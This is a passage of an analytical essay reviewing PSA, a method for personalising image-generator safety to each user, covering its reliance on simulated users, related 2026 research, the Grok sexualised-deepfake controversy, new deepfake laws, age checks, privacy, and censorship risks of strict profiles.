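The main weakness of PSA's evidence is that it includes no real users' preferences. GPT-4.1-mini inferred what the simulated users would ban and later judged whether the images suited them. If it incorrectly infers what a 60-year-old Christian woman objects to, the training data and the test will share the error, and PSA will score well for reproducing it.

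The earlier version of the paper printed the instructions for inferring the bans. The language model was to forbid sexual content, self-harm and violence for anyone under 18 or with an unstable mental condition. It was to consider forbidding hate and propaganda for Muslims, Christians and Buddhists, and shocking content and harassment for people in poor physical health. These rules are partly stereotypes, with no reason given why an atheist would mind hateful images less than a Buddhist, or why a physical illness would make someone more sensitive to harassment. Rastogi and colleagues did find that real raters from different demographic groups judged harm differently, but they measured those differences by asking the raters.

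Lei and colleagues used human experts in two checks. In the first, three experts reviewed 300 image-text pairs to see whether the harmful image showed the intended concept and whether the rewritten prompt had removed it. They agreed closely with one another, and the automatic labels scored an F1 of 91.3 against their consensus. In the second, three experts judged 120 test cases that the language model had also judged. The model agreed with their majority on 88.3% of the comparisons between two images and 84.2% of the pass-or-fail decisions. It was slightly stricter than the experts about ambiguous images, which may have favoured PSA over methods that suppress less.

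These checks suggest that the pictures are labeled correctly and that the judge can apply a given list of preferences, but they don't test whether anyone holds those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that simulated profiles may miss the complexity of real users, and that PSA assumes well-defined preferences.

Other studies that simulate people suggest this is a serious limitation. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested whether language models could predict real people's decisions about privacy. Demographics alone helped less than either past experiences or stated attitudes. The best result, 40.4%, came from giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a person's experiences and attitudes. Privacy decisions differ from tolerance for disturbing pictures, but the pattern matches PSA's own comparison of traits and lists.

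Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily make a simulated person more realistic. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared language models' design preferences with those of real participants. Generic personas produced much the same preferences as detailed ones based on the participants' demographics and personalities. The models' reasons often read like impersonal guidelines, and they differed from people's reasons even when both preferred the same design. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites earlier findings that persona instructions can amplify stereotypes. A set of 1,000 simulated users may therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct points of view.

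*CuRSE-Bench* includes a safeguard that Sage lacks. Its simulated judges include an anthropologist of the Middle East, whose instructions list specific regional knowledge, such as coded insults against religious minorities. The benchmark also uses a judge with no cultural background and another with only a general instruction, to show what the persona adds. These personas still represent a specialist's knowledge rather than how ordinary people in a region feel.

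### Related work in 2026

No independent group appears to have replicated PSA's results. Newer methods are better at matching images to a user's taste, and some of their ideas could transfer to safety.

*Premier* (2026) learns a vector for each user from images the user prefers, with no written description. Its training pushes different users' vectors apart, which might help with PSA's tendency to treat users alike. For a new user with little data, it mixes the vectors of existing users. This is reasonable for taste, since someone can like a style halfway between two others, but it is riskier for safety. Mixing the vectors of a user who bans gore and one who allows it could produce a picture with some gore, which would break the first user's rule and disappoint the second.

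*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) leaves the image model unchanged and instead fits a small scoring function to each user's past choices between pairs of real images, then uses the score to guide generation. Unlike PSA, it doesn't need an adapter trained on the policies of many users. But the score measures how much a user would like an image, so an image with prohibited content could still score well if it were attractive in other ways. To enforce a ban, an operator would need to give prohibited content a penalty large enough to outweigh everything else in the score.

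A service could also learn users' limits from their own decisions. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes such a system for text. Each time a user flags a post or lets it pass, the system updates that person's thresholds on ten scales, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. It also tracks how much feedback each person has given, so it can rely less on a profile based on few decisions. An image service could build PSA's lists in a similar way, although users would first have to see some of the pictures they want to avoid.

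Better data remains scarce. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a benchmark for personalised safety in models that answer questions about images, uses real photographs but generated questions and user profiles, because records that combine an image, a question and the person's background are extremely rare. A direct test of PSA would need fewer kinds of data. Volunteers could write their own lists of banned and allowed content, enter prompts and judge the resulting pictures.

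## What a user's choice can and cannot decide

Users who write their own lists of banned and allowed content are the best judges of what they can bear to see. But many images harm people other than the user. If a man turns a female colleague's photograph into a sexual image, he harms her even if his settings allow the image.

The earlier formula for a filter's threshold counted only the user's own losses. Adding other people's losses gives

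$$p^*=\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{others}}}$$

where $C_{\text{others}}$ is the harm that everyone else suffers when the filter lets a harmful picture through. Suppose a wrong block costs the horror artist 4 units and a miss costs nothing. If the picture affects nobody else, the threshold is 100%, as before. But suppose the request could produce a sexual image of a real woman who hasn't agreed to it, and that such an image would cost her 96 units. The threshold then falls to 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The artist's preferences determine the first two costs but have no bearing on the third.

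### Four requests

| Request | Who could come to harm | What should settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An anatomical drawing | A viewer who doesn't want to see nudity | The viewer's choice |
| A gory film still | A viewer who finds gore distressing | The viewer's choice, or a parent's for a child |
| A sexual image of a real person | The person in the picture | That person's consent, which a child can't give |
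| A fabricated news photograph | People who later believe it | Its purpose, its label and the rules on deception |

An anatomical drawing of an invented body depicts no real person who could be harmed. The medical educator can allow it and the parent can block it, and neither choice affects the other. For a picture of a real patient, the patient's consent also matters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which restricts AI systems that make intimate images of real people, exempts medical images if the patient has explicitly consented. It also lets doctors use such images for diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

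Whether to generate a gory still from an imaginary horror film is also mostly the user's choice. But a setting that allows gore shouldn't let a user put a neighbour's face on the victim, because the image could be used as a threat and would frighten the neighbour regardless of how the user feels about gore.

Only the person depicted can give permission for a sexual image of a real person, and the image model normally cannot verify whether they have. Under the EU regulation, systems intended for such images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. For a general-purpose service, it is usually simpler to refuse every such request, though this also means refusing an adult who wants a nude self-portrait.

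The person who requests a fabricated news photograph knows that it's fake, but the people it could deceive see it later, and the service never learns their preferences. The same picture of a bombed embassy could be a film prop, an exercise for a class on misinformation or an attempt to start a panic. Labels can reduce the danger without a ban on the picture. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes have needed a label in the EU since 2 August 2026, and AI-made content also has to carry machine-readable marks. But a visible label no longer helps once someone crops it out. The Commission is also revising its election guidelines for online platforms to address generative AI, according to its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*.

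### Where to put the safety floor

Lei and colleagues, who developed PSA, propose a "Universal Safety Floor" for objectively harmful content, with personal settings only for subjective preferences. If $F$ is the set of things the floor bans and $B(u)$ is the set that user $u$ bans, the service should block anything in

$$F\cup B(u)$$

which contains everything on either list. Users can add to their own list but can't remove anything from $F$.

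Their example of floor content is child sexual abuse material, which hardly anyone would dispute. What else belongs there is harder to say, and PSA's categories don't separate harm to the viewer from harm to others. Users can allow hate, harassment and propaganda, all of which can hurt other people. If a user allows hate, training rewards the model for drawing the hateful scene. The L1 profile includes non-consensual content as a personal ban, so another profile could presumably allow it. The three categories that PSA treats as unsafe for everybody also include some pictures that may harm nobody, such as a burglary in a comic strip or a cartoon character drawn for the studio that owns it.

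Some pictures could be classified either as banned for everyone or as the user's choice. A fake photograph of a minister taking a bribe might count as political misinformation, which PSA would ban, or as propaganda, which a user can allow.

There is a case for letting users adjust the filters on hate and propaganda. A museum may want a racist caricature for an exhibition about racism, and a history teacher may want a mock wartime poster. Most of the damage comes when someone publishes such a picture or sends it to a target, which the image model can't detect. On this view, social networks and criminal law should set the fixed limits for these categories. However, moderators usually remove a picture only after people have seen it. A service could instead block hateful content for ordinary accounts, whatever their settings, and unlock it for organisations that have stated their purpose and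 can be held accountable for how they use it.

### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users turned ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Users often made and published the images in the same place, so little could stop an image from being published once it was made.

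Children were among the victims. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

X and xAI have argued that the user is responsible. When Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January, X pointed to a statement that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

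In other lawsuits, the plaintiffs blame the maker. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, now xAI's parent company (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The attorneys general argue that Elon Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*).

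A user can be guilty of making an illegal image while the company is also at fault for making it easy. Punishing users one at a time does little to stop thousands of them, and it comes only after the victim has been harmed. Minimum safeguards built into the software can prevent at least some of that harm.

Regulators have been slow. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the Grok case in October, and the European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its own service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes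 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit deepfakes still on the Grok platform.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes

Legislators have now set some of the minimum restrictions that apply whatever a user chooses. The deadlines in the table come from *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

| | Main rule on sexual images of real adults | Deadline for platforms to remove one |
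| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish one without consent, even if AI made it | 48 hours |
| United Kingdom | It is a crime to share, create or request one without consent | 48 hours |
| European Union | The AI Act bans AI systems that make them without consent, under certain conditions | None |

The US and UK rules mainly concern what people and platforms do with images, while the new EU rule applies to the image generator itself. The EU rule took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

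A company breaks the EU rule if it offers a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with its system without major technical changes. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms.

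The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, prompt guardrails and output filters. A company can therefore use filters, in-model alignment or both, as long as they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. No safeguard described so far stops every attack, so courts will have much to decide. The Commission is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

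Legislators drew the ban narrowly to protect free expression. It covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's exposed intimate parts or show that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or nudes that don't depict an identifiable person. It also allows edits that remove a hijab or put a real woman in a bikini, provided the bikini covers what the regulation lists as intimate. British law is somewhat stricter about clothing and can treat a picture of someone in underwear as intimate. A company that follows only the EU rule will still allow some edits that people experience as sexual humiliation or a violation of their privacy.

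The AI Act's ban on use applies only to "deployers" who set out to make the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law has to cover most individual offenders.

Enforcement will be difficult because many of the worst services are small and based abroad. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or linked to deepfake pornography. They summarise this as one in six women members, but their count includes weak traces, such as search results for pages that may never have held an image. They found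 manipulated images still online for only eight members. For 22 members, they found pages that advertised a nudifying tool beside the member's biography or portrait.

### Adult modes and age checks

An adult mode is a user-specific policy with one switch, which lets adults see content that a service hides by default. This is sensible for images that affect only the viewer. But the switch records only what the user wants, so it gives the service no information about the person in an uploaded photograph.

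xAI's version is Grok's "spicy mode". When The Verge tried it at its launch in August 2025, the app asked for the tester's age but not for proof. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits allege that xAI built the mode to produce nudity, according to an Associated Press report in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If a service with such a mode also accepts photographs, it needs a separate check for real people that stays on when the adult setting is on.

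OpenAI has been more cautious. It proposed letting adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, then postponed the plan several times. The plan still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). It was for conversations, so it might not change the rules for pictures.

OpenAI has instead put more effort into restricting teenagers. In August it announced a teen version of ChatGPT in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate draws on the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how long the account has existed, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a report on OpenAI's support pages by the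 Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The system can overrule a date of birth a user has entered. An adult placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

Like other filters, age estimation can make many mistakes even when its error rate is low. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its system recognises 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and leave 10,000 minors with adult settings. The misclassified adults would have to choose between a restricted service and proving their age to a company they may never have heard of.

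Some regulators now require age checks. In September, Ofcom fined an online pornography provider £700,000 for having none, and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information. It also warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to add measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom). Age checks are meant to protect young viewers, while the other measures are meant to protect the people shown in images, so neither can replace the other.

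### Lies, sensitive data and stereotypes

Users can lie about who they are. A 14-year-old can claim to be 30, and anyone can claim to be a surgeon. For most settings this matters little, because an adult who falsely claims to enjoy gore will only get gory pictures. Lying also doesn't get anyone past the floor, which is the same for every user. False claims do matter when a setting protects users from their own choices, as with children, or when it unlocks something risky for members of a profession. A service can handle the professional cases by giving access to a hospital or publisher, which then decides who gets an account. For children it needs an age check, though a teenager can get around any check by borrowing a parent's phone.

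Privacy is a harder problem. PSA's simulated profiles include religion and mental and physical health, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats as special categories of data. Companies generally may not process such data without explicit consent or another listed exception. In 2026, the EU let more companies use it to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Choosing a user's pictures is a different purpose, so a service would probably need explicit consent.

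A service could avoid asking about religion or health by storing only a list of unwanted content, though the list itself can be sensitive. A person who bans pictures of self-harm, hospitals and scales may have revealed an illness, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. But the list holds less information than a full profile, and the service can delete an entry as soon as the user does. Software could also keep the list on the user's device and send only the rules that a particular request needs.

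Inferring limits from traits also stereotypes people. A service might hide pictures of wine from a Muslim who writes about vineyards, or pictures of grief from someone with depression who paints it. Lei and colleagues recognise this risk and say that real systems should put explicit user settings ahead of automated inference. The evidence supports this, since demographic traits predicted real people's ratings poorly and explicit lists did better than traits in PSA's own test. Age is a partial exception because the law gives adults responsibility for children, so a service has a reason to use it even though it is also a crude guide to what a person can tolerate.

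### Strict profiles set by someone else

The safety floor limits how permissive a user's settings can be, but Lei and colleagues propose no limit on how strict someone else can make them. The technique that keeps zombies out of a five-year-old's images would work just as well for a government that wanted to block pictures of protests. Because PSA replaces a banned scene with an ordinary one, the user might not notice that anything was blocked.

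Whether this amounts to censorship depends on who sets the profile and whether the user has an alternative. Few people would object to a parent choosing pictures for a five-year-old. A 17-year-old who wants accurate drawings about contraception has a much stronger claim to see them, even if a parent objects. An employer can reasonably restrict a work account, since employees can use another service at home. A state can restrict every service at once, which leaves adults without an alternative.

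Some state restrictions are justified, and the EU's reasoning for its ban on intimate deepfakes is one example of a justification. In the regulation, the EU acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression. It defends the ban as closely tailored and proportionate because it protects the rights of others, covers only realistic images of identifiable people and excludes images made with consent. A ban on pictures of protests would be hard to justify under those tests. But the tests protect people only where courts can enforce them, and no feature of an image model can substitute for that enforcement.

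A service with strict settings can at least tell users which rules are in force, who set them, and when a rule has changed a picture. Attackers can also learn from these notices, so a service might omit them for content that is blocked whatever the user chooses.

Personal settings could also narrow what people see. Lei and colleagues warn of "visual echo chambers" but don't measure the effect. Unlike with a social media feed, the user of an image generator usually chooses the subject, so the danger lies in how the model draws it. If a student who has banned violence asks for the trenches of the First World War, the model might produce a comfortable but misleading picture of soldiers in clean uniforms. A refusal, or a note that the picture leaves something out, would be more honest. The service could also offer to suspend the ban for one picture, so the student can reconsider when there is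 a good reason to see the violence.

### Ways of learning a user's policy

Inference from traits takes no effort from the user, but it has the faults described above. Inference from behaviour is more personal because it uses what someone has accepted or rejected, but the motives behind those choices are hard to infer. A moderator who looks at violent pictures all day may hate them, and a user who skips a nude may have disliked the lighting. The service also has to keep a record of what the person looked at, and it can detect a limit only after showing the person something that crosses it.

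Explicit settings avoid most of this. Users can read them, correct them and take them to another service. But people rarely study a settings page, and broad categories are a poor match for what they want to block. Someone who ticks "no violence" may not have been thinking of boxing, the crucifixion or slapstick cartoons.

Asking the user a few questions is a middle course, and the best evidence for it comes from language models. The same answer can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another, depending on their background or condition. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive fields, each with and without information about the user. Across six language models, providing this information raised safety scores by 43.2%.

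Some facts about the user helped more than others, so the researchers also built RAISE, an agent that chooses what to ask. It worked without further training of the models, asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. A short conversation can therefore provide useful context, at least for written answers.

In PENGUIN, which doesn't test images, a model needs enough information about a user's situation to answer one question safely, whereas an image service needs the user's limits for many future requests. PSA has seven adjustable categories, which give 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations of bans. Three yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most eight of them. Open questions can gather more, and people's bans are probably somewhat correlated, but a service shouldn't rely on three answers to cover everything a person wants to avoid.

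The service could instead start with cautious defaults and ask only when a request involves a category the user hasn't decided on. Before drawing a battlefield, for example, it could ask whether to show wounds, and whether to remember the answer. Because the question is in words, the user doesn't have to see an upsetting picture before deciding. The service may not need to train a separate model for each person to apply these answers. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* shows that software can steer a language model's internal activations away from content that a particular user doesn't want, with little loss of helpfulness.

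If a service asked too many questions, people would learn to click "yes" without reading, as they have with cookie banners. For a child's account, the service should ask the parent. It shouldn't ask the user at all about a request to undress someone in a photograph.
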